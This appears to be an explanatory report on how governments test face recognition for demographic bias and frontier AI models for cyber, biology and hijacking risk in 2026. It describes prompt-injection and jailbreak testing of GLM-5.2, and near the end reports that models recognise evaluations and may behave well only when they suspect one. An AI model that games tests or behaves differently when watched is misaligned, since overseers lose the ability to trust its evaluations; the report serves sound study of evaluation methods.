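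Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that live recognition with a watchlist of 178,000 images produced no false positives at thresholds of 0.64 or higher. At 0.60 to 0.62 it produced eight, with no statistically significant difference between groups. The police had been using 0.6. Eight errors are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference, but ID Tech took the study as evidence that developers can reduce or even eliminate racial bias. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told members of Parliament that the tests were a snapshot of one version of one system.

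In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published a test with much worse results. It covered the Cognitec software that police forces across the country use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 of these searches a month, among some 19 million photos of people in custody.

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It used photos of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. The photos included custody-style portraits, selfies and ordinary snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. The database combined volunteers' reference photos with about 180,000 real custody photos, split equally by sex and among Asian, black and white people. NPL ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database and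 3,914 for volunteers who were not.

Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the searches for enrolled people. With a threshold, the results were:

| | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person returned, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| False positive rate (FPIR), all groups | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
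| FPIR, black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| FPIR, black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| FPIR, Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| FPIR, Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| FPIR, white women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| FPIR, white men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

News reports said that false positives were almost 100 times as common for black women as for white women, based on rates of 9.9% and 0.1% at a threshold of 0.80. The test had 82 white women with about ten photos each, so the 0.1% is probably a single false positive, and the factor of 100 is very uncertain. But the difference itself is not due to chance. At a threshold of 0.75, where there were more errors to count, the rate for black women was 12 times as high, and at 0.70 it was about five times as high.

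NPL calls a system equitable if differences between groups are absent, not statistically significant, or of no consequence to the people affected. The second condition is too lenient. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returned a false positive in 1.2% of searches for black women and in none for white people, but NPL considered the differences there too small to be statistically significant. A smaller test would find fewer significant differences and so would pass more systems. The 2024 international standard deals with this by having testers decide beforehand how large a difference they need to detect.

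A false positive mainly affects the person whose custody photo the search returns, who may become a suspect. NPL estimated who these people would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women were 1% of the arrests in NPL's figures but would be 9% of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men were 69% of the arrests and would be 29% of the false top candidates.

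Police can't simply apply the laboratory's error rates to their own searches, partly because the real database is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If false positives rose in proportion to database size, the overall rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become nearly 20%, though some software adjusts its scores to prevent this. The volunteers' photos were also sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while police often search with frames from security cameras.

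### The threshold that police reversed

The Home Office summarized the results more gently. It wrote that at the setting police use, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches if that person was in the database, and was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It didn't say what the setting was. In NPL's table, the rate is above 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where black women had a false positive rate of roughly 10% or more.

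Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the problem since September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

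Those two figures don't show whether the police were right to object. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of the correct matches. Most of the leads that police lost may therefore have been false, or they may have been correct but scored low because of poor photos. To find out, the police would need to follow up a sample of the lost leads and count how many were correct.

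The Home Office responded mainly that people review the results. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must examine every possible match, and police may not act on the software's result alone. NPL's test did not include human review, so it provides no evidence that reviewers correct the bias. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to examine the matter. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned by mistake.

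The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only days before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The software was also old. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that police were using version 5.5, from 2020, although Cognitec had reached version 5.9 and versions after 5.5 had done better in NIST's tests. A buyer who looked up Cognitec's latest NIST score in 2025 would have learned little about the software police were using.

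### Complaints that the tests are unrealistic

Critics often object that NIST's photos are too good, which is true of the mugshots and visa portraits behind its best-known figures. NIST has responded by adding worse photos, including the webcam, kiosk and "wild" pictures in its search tests. In *Drivers for Development and Use of Face Image Quality Assessment Algorithms*, Grother (2021) arranges photos by how far the person cooperates, from passport-style portraits to covert pictures and public video. A police force that searches with covert pictures should ignore results from the portrait end of that range.

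Another complaint, which NIST concedes, is that developers may submit software they don't sell. Grother and colleagues call the algorithms prototypes and write that NIST can't confirm whether any of them has ever been used. As a solution, they propose that an agency give a laboratory its installed algorithm and its own photos. NIST and the border authorities had planned such a test in 2019, but the pandemic and other problems prevented it. NPL's test shows that the installed version can be tested.

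NIST's main tests also use still photos, while some police forces scan crowds with live video. NIST runs a separate video evaluation, and NPL has tested live recognition on video. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* (March 2026) describes a test for UK police with watchlists of up to 180,000 people.

### When a bad photo still matches

If poor photos cause errors, an agency might use software to reject them before the search. The best-known free program for this is the Open Source Face Image Quality tool (OFIQ), which Germany's information security office developed. It rates a single photo according to an international standard.

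In 2026 Homeland Security published a study in which the Maryland Test Facility tried OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems. Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases* reports that the systems accurately matched many faces that OFIQ had rated very low. Rejecting low-rated photos didn't substantially reduce errors, and in some cases retaking them didn't significantly improve their quality. OFIQ may still help an agency choose the best of several photos. Singal (2026), in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*, reports that tests by NIST and the UN refugee agency also found that poor quality scores don't always predict failed matches.

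Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reports that the researcher Christoph Busch defended the tool, pointing out that OFIQ did best in a NIST comparison at predicting low similarity scores. Both findings can be true, because a bad photo may lower a genuine pair's score from very high to fairly high, and the pair still matches if the new score is above the threshold. As recognition software improves, more bad photos will match despite their quality.

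A rating of one photo also can't fully predict the result of comparing two. In *When High-Quality Face Images Match Poorly*, Beveridge, Phillips and colleagues studied the FRVT 2006 photos and found that few were of poor quality. Much more often, two photos that were hard to match with each other were easy to match with other photos.

Police should be careful about applying the Homeland Security result to security video. The study covered the department's own uses, and many of its photos show travelers facing a camera. It doesn't show that the still in the Williams case was good enough to search with.

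### Test results in laws and purchases

A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) explains that the ministry chose an Idemia algorithm as the planned replacement for the UK's police software. It held an open competition, and the criteria included performance in the ministry's own test environment. NPL then tested the chosen version and found settings that combined high accuracy with no significant difference between groups. The ministry planned to try it in operation in 2026 and to monitor it afterward. This is close to the sequence that the FRVT 2000 testers recommended, although the Cognitec software had been in use for years before police chiefs learned of NPL's findings.

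The law can also create a need for tests. In Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), a minister said the Home Office commissioned the Cognitec test so that police forces could check they were meeting their legal duty on equality.

Since 2022, Virginia law has allowed police to use only algorithms that have achieved at least 98% true positives on a relevant set of photos in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. But the law sets no matching limit on false positives. In NPL's test, the Cognitec software exceeded 98% true positives at a threshold of 0.70 but returned a false positive in a third of searches for people who weren't in the database. Whether an algorithm qualifies also depends on which photos count as relevant. NEC's 2018 algorithm would have passed easily on mugshots but failed badly on "wild" photos.

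The Virginia law makes a NIST score work like a certificate, although NIST does not certify products. Vendors also make NIST results sound like certification in their advertising. IDEMIA (2022) presented its rankings as "further evidence of the highest standard we have set". A ranking doesn't show how a product will perform with an agency's own cameras and staff.

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, used NIST's results in a more limited way in their 2024 study of face recognition. They cited the results as evidence that accuracy had improved but still differed between groups, and recommended that NIST continue its testing. But they did not think accuracy alone justified using the technology, because even a system that made no mistakes could threaten privacy and civil liberties.

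## How governments test frontier AI models in 2026

NIST also houses the US government's main center for testing frontier AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*, President Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published work carries the name CAISI.

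### Access by agreement

Developers don't have to take part in NIST's tests of frontier AI models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the center's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The mandate lists no power to demand a model or stop a release. It also includes checking foreign systems for backdoors, tracking international competition, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Because of that last duty, the center has a reason to want American models to look good, so it matters how much of its method outsiders can check.

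In May 2026 the center signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that these built on earlier partnerships that the parties had renegotiated. In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not released the text. Outsiders therefore can't see what developers who follow the framework have agreed to.

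CAISI has published some details of its access to models. It tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. For capability tests, it uses versions that aren't available to the public. Their system-level safeguards, such as software that detects and blocks dangerous requests, are switched off, but the model's trained tendency to refuse remains. CAISI needs no agreement to test open-weight models, because their developers have published the weights, the numbers that make up the model. It downloads the weights and runs the models on its own servers.

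The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as a research body. It had no legal power to require developers to provide models, so it too relied on their consent.

Published evaluations cover Chinese and American models unevenly. Among the center's 2026 publications, NIST lists evaluations of four named models, all Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. American models appear in them as comparisons. In 2024, however, the center's predecessor and the UK institute published a joint pre-release test of an American model.

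The center has also begun to work for federal buyers. It has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, to support evaluation when agencies procure AI. In October 2026 the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

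### The assessment of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model, on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, covers what the model can do, how easily an attacker can take control of it, and how often it refuses dangerous requests. CAISI published a narrower assessment, of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities, on September 17.

For capability, CAISI used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. It compared GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scores are percentages:

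| Benchmark and task | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: build attacks on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | Not tested | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond: solve 285 hacking puzzles | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench: rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
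| SWE-Bench Verified: fix 489 real software problems | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience: science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| OTIS AIME 2025: 30 math problems | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100 ± 0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |
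| PUMaC 2024: 55 math problems | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.0 |
| SMT 2025: 58 math problems | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 95.0 ± 3.5 |

The figure after each ± is one standard error, so a 95% margin is about twice as wide. On the hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 9.1 points. The standard error of that difference is √(2.9² + 3.0²), or 4.2, so the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 31-point gap to GPT-5.5 is far too large to attribute to chance. Every score on the math tests is 95% or higher, so they hardly separate the models. CAISI ran the math tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, which is more than the largest gap between any two models on those tests.

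Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test CAISI built and has not published, so developers can't have trained on its tasks. GLM-5.2 trails Mythos Preview by 14 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 38 on PortBench. The gap could be wider on PortBench because GLM-5.2 was trained on public test questions or because PortBench is harder, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which.

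CAISI mostly doesn't state how many times each model attempted each task, but the standard errors allow a guess. If a model attempted each of 285 puzzles once and solved 39.3%, the standard error would be √(0.393 × 0.607/285), or 2.9%, which matches the table. On PUMaC, a score of 95.5% would mean solving 52.5 of 55 problems, so the model must have attempted each problem more than once. The standard error of 1.4% matches 220 attempts, or four per problem.

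The models worked on the software tasks and hacking puzzles as agents, so they could run programs, see the results and try again until they had used up a budget of weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text). CAISI counts text the model writes in full, new text it reads at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, at a further 2%. A model that wrote 200,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 400,000 were new, would use 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000 weighted tokens, just under the 500,000 allowed for each SWE-Bench problem. The hacking puzzles and PortBench allowed a million. A model that needs more tokens to reach an answer scores worse under such a limit. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of the budget, the instructions and the software around the model.

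### From nine scores to a gap in months

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI borrows item response theory from school examinations. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. On CAISI's scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, that chance is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(\theta-\delta)/400}}$$

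A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A model 400 points better has odds of 10 to 1, so it succeeds 91% of the time, and one 800 points better succeeds 99% of the time. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. For overall capability, CAISI fitted 35 models on 15 benchmarks, including older ones from its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted only some of the hacking puzzles, so CAISI used the fit to predict how it would have done on the rest, and the 32% in the table is partly based on that prediction.

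By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. When CAISI fitted cyber tasks separately, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The two results differ because a model can be better at one kind of work than another, which a single θ can't represent.

CAISI now summarizes its evaluations as a lag of this kind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes its 2025 report, which found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. By the spring of 2026, CAISI's main finding about DeepSeek V4 Pro was that it trailed the US frontier by about eight months, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

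### Hijacking and refusals

CAISI's security test puts a model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hides an attacker's instructions among them. For each combination of model, attacker's goal and hiding place, CAISI used one set of cases to pick the most effective of 31 published attacks, then measured that attack on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then did five independent runs of an automated system that keeps generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. This experiment covered one goal and one hiding place, so it supports only a tentative ranking.

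CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse 30 openly malicious hacking requests, sent first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). The model refused most of them either way. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks without any stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI scored those answers for compliance and detail but not correctness, so the result doesn't show how useful they would be to someone making a weapon.

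CAISI tested the American models in this comparison with their public safeguards switched on. It tested GLM-5.2 as a downloaded copy would run, with only the safeguards it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. CAISI did not test the model on Z.ai's own website, where its answers may differ.

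### British and joint results

AISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tasks and reached a similar conclusion. On narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concludes that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement on the comparison with Opus 4.6 is good evidence for it.

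In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. Moonshot released the model on July 16, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, before the planned release of the model's weights. One test used a simulated company network with about 20 computers, on which a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

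Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models did so six or seven times in ten. One success in ten attempts proves that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institutes limit their conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker has already entered.

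The joint assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, so the gap is nearly three standard errors. The model and the 41 flaws were the same, so the procedure probably changed, such as the settings or the number of attempts. A standard error calculated within one test doesn't account for such changes.

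### NIST's guidance on benchmark statistics

NIST is trying to write down how such tests should be done. This work was still just starting in early 2026, and NIST has described consistent practice as "only beginning".

That phrase comes from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, by March 31. The guide covers choosing a benchmark to suit the purpose of the test, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents its researchers' own findings on how reliably AI agents perform.

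A companion publication from February 2026, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. NIST's *New Report* explains its main distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions the test samples. The estimates of the two are nearly the same, but their margins of error are very different.

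Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions, ten times each. It always gets 60 of them right, gets 20 right half the time, and always gets the other 20 wrong. Its score is 70%. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from questions on which the model is inconsistent. With n questions, k attempts at each, and sᵢ² for the variance of the results on question i,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i^2}{k}}$$

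Only the 20 inconsistent questions contribute, and the standard error is about 0.7 points. For generalized accuracy, the tester must also allow for the luck of which questions are in the test. If s is the standard deviation of the 100 question averages,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{generalized}}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here s is 0.40, so the standard error is 4.0 points. If a second model with a similar pattern of answers scores 74%, it is almost certainly better on these 100 questions. But the tester can't yet tell whether it is better at this kind of question in general, at least not without comparing the two models question by question.

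A third calculation treats all 1,000 answers as independent and gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy. The standard errors on CAISI's math tests in July, five months after AI 800-3 came out, match this calculation. If GLM-5.2 tended to fail the same PUMaC problems every time, the standard error for problems of that kind would be closer to 2.8 points than 1.4.

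AI 800-3 also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. Like item response theory, they estimate a capability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. NIST tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks and got narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy. The method requires extra assumptions about the data, some of which a tester can check.

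The method can also separate two kinds of failure. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On the set involving simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. They were more likely to give different answers to the same question on the other set, which involves judging whether arguments are valid. A user could catch some of these inconsistent errors by asking again.

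In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched a program that tests volunteers' models on data the models have not seen. On November 24 it opened a draft on evaluating uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, for comment until February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

Other governments are working on guidance too. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes NAAIMES, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union that completed its first guidance document in July. The document (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, attempts to break safeguards, or the problems specific to testing agents. Much of what CAISI did with GLM-5.2 falls within these topics, though the network refers readers to AI 800-2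 and other documents for agents.

### Testers inside the companies

Private organizations get some of the closest access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

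OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In both cases the company chose its assessors and decided what they could see. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors whom the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because CAISI and AISI also test models, but they too need the developer's consent to test a closed model.

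### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed to end that dependence. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations of models but no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so testing would come first.

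The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months.

A fourth proposal, U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), keeps to the voluntary approach. The Senate bill's section on CAISI is under a title on voluntary standards, metrics and evaluation tools.

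## Which features of the face tests carry over to frontier AI

When NIST's AI Safety Institute was new, Marcel2, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that FRVT is weak evidence for trusting NIST's tests of language models, because face recognition is so much easier to measure. Two photos either show the same person or don't, but there may be no way to score a trait such as persuasiveness beyond reasonable dispute.

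Marcel2 adds that the government had an advantage with faces because it had collected and labeled millions of photos, but that it has no such advantage with text. Marcel2 also argues that government moves more slowly than AI, and that NIST hadn't kept up with private and academic benchmarks for language models or for recognizing objects in photos. Marcel2 would prefer that the federal government fund companies and academics to build benchmarks, for example through prize competitions.

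Marcel2's handwriting example is weaker, because testing software on unfamiliar writers is a reasonable way to find out whether it works on people it wasn't trained on, as Marcel2 partly concedes. NIST once published handwriting samples for training and testing software, with Census Bureau employees' writing in the training set and high school students' in the test set. The AI researcher Yann LeCun recombined them into MNIST, which became far more popular than the original sets. For searches, FRVT was technically better than the public dataset MegaFace, which could not measure false alarms, though Marcel2 doubts that FRVT was better than such datasets.

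A commenter who is a chemical engineer raised a different problem with applying ordinary technical standards to language models. Such standards define a test so exactly that any laboratory can repeat it, but if the test is a fixed list of prompts, a model can learn the answers. It could also learn to recognize the test and behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. The commenter concluded that such a test reveals nothing useful about the model.

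### Tasks with an answer to check

Many of the tasks that governments care about have definite answers. A computer can check whether a program runs correctly, or whether an attack on a simulated network reaches its last step. These labels can be more reliable than NIST's, because a clerk may have filed a face photo under the wrong name.

Persuasion is harder to test, but a tester could compare how many people take some action after talking to a model with how many take it without talking to one. Each trial then has a definite outcome, though the result would still depend heavily on which people and which action the tester chose. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists one benchmark of this kind, PersuasionBench. It also points out that studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task need human subjects and a lot of time, so they rarely fit into the period before a release.

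When nobody can check an outcome, people have to grade the answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls a benchmark result incomplete if its authors don't report how well the graders agreed. The raw percentage of agreement can mislead. Suppose two graders each mark 10% of answers as dangerous and agree on 88% of all answers. If they had marked answers at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

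$$\kappa=\frac{0.88-0.82}{1-0.82}=0.33$$

A kappa of 0.33 is poor. No face test had labels this unreliable.

*Measurement Without Validity* also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. These are among the abilities that regulators most want to know about. However, O'Brien lists a benchmark for self-replication, RepliBench.

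Testers can make an unfamiliar score easier to interpret by giving people the same task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares AI with human experts. A minister who hears that a model completed 17 of the 32 steps in an attack learns little without knowing that the whole attack would take an expert about 20 hours. The weak comparison with students in FRVT 2006 showed that the human baseline needs as much care as the rest of the test.

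### Secret questions instead of a data advantage

Marcel2 suggests that FRVT may be valuable largely because developers can't easily cheat on it. If so, the government's lack of an advantage in text matters less, because a tester can keep text questions secret too.

Research on public face datasets shows how much a test can understate a model's errors when the test data is not secret. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) tested the same model before and after removing from the test only the people who seemed to be in its training data. The miss rate rose to 3.6 times its original level at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and to 13.9 times at 1 in a million. Removing the same number of people at random did not have this effect.

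Training teaches the network to tell apart the people in its training data, so the highest impostor scores fall. The tester then sets a lower threshold for the same false match rate, and fewer genuine pairs score below it. The example is extreme, since the audit flagged 88.6% of the people in that test as also being in the training data. But the overlap also distorted comparisons between models, and removing it halved one model's apparent lead over another.

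A government tester therefore needs some good unpublished questions, and experts' time to write them, rather than more text than the companies have. In defense, the government holds text that companies lack. But *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) describes agreements under which AI companies will build custom models for classified use, partly by fine-tuning them on the defense department's data. Once a company has trained a model on that data, a tester can no longer use the data to test how that model handles unseen material.

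Test questions are also harder to keep secret when the model is closed. NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers and, according to *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025), doesn't test cloud services. CAISI reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the cloud, so its questions leave its own computers. A developer can promise not to keep them, but the tester has to rely on that promise. The tester can download an open-weight model and keep the questions to itself, so at present CAISI can protect its questions best when it tests Chinese models.

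Secrecy also has a drawback. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* objects that independent experts can't check NIST's hidden photos for flaws. Its method uses only recently published images, which are unlikely to be in any training set. Testers of language models could likewise write new questions for each round and publish them afterward.

Hidden questions can also measure the wrong thing. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds. They compared public benchmarks with benchmarks that hid both their questions and the weight given to each skill. Hiding both narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it can't be more than that because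 they chose the customers' needs themselves.

### Learning a test and recognizing one

The face tests show that a test can be repeatable without being learnable, contrary to the commenter's assumption. NIST publishes how it forms pairs, sets thresholds and counts failures, but not the photos, so another laboratory can follow the same procedure with its own photos. A standard for language models could likewise specify how to write, run and score the questions without listing them.

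A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is a harder problem. Face recognition software gains nothing from detecting a test, because it still has to recognize the faces to tell a genuine pair from an impostor pair. Similarly, a model that detects a hacking test still has to find a way in. But a model could pass a test of how it chooses to behave by behaving well only when it suspects one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own scoring, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts. NIST never had to solve this problem for face recognition, so its methods don't offer a remedy.

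### One task and one interface

A verification algorithm takes two photos and returns one number, but a frontier model can do thousands of kinds of work, so testers have to agree on which ones to measure. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) points out that EU law already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to use standardized evaluations "reflecting the state of the art". Yet no evaluation of biosecurity risk is generally accepted.

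The face tests became narrow because agencies brought particular problems, such as checking visa applicants. Testers can narrow AI tests in the same way. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) turns real uses of AI into test scenarios. NIST staff reviewed the work, and the US Treasury arranged for financial industry experts to check the scenarios.

In both fields, testers still have to measure how well a scenario predicts what happens in use before a buyer can rely on the score. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI's safety evaluations of AI agents with similar situations in production. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in production. Face recognition algorithms usually do better in tests than in use, because test photos tend to be of higher quality than those from a shop's security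 camera.

Although language models seem to share an interface, with text going in and text coming out, their scores also depend on the instructions, as CAISI's math tests showed, and on the software around the model and how long it may work. In the face tests, each developer makes such choices and submits a finished software library. A tester of AI models could similarly let each developer choose the settings within a fixed budget. This would be a fair way to compare products but a poor way to estimate misuse, because developers have little reason to find the settings that would help an attacker most.

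### Comparing results over time

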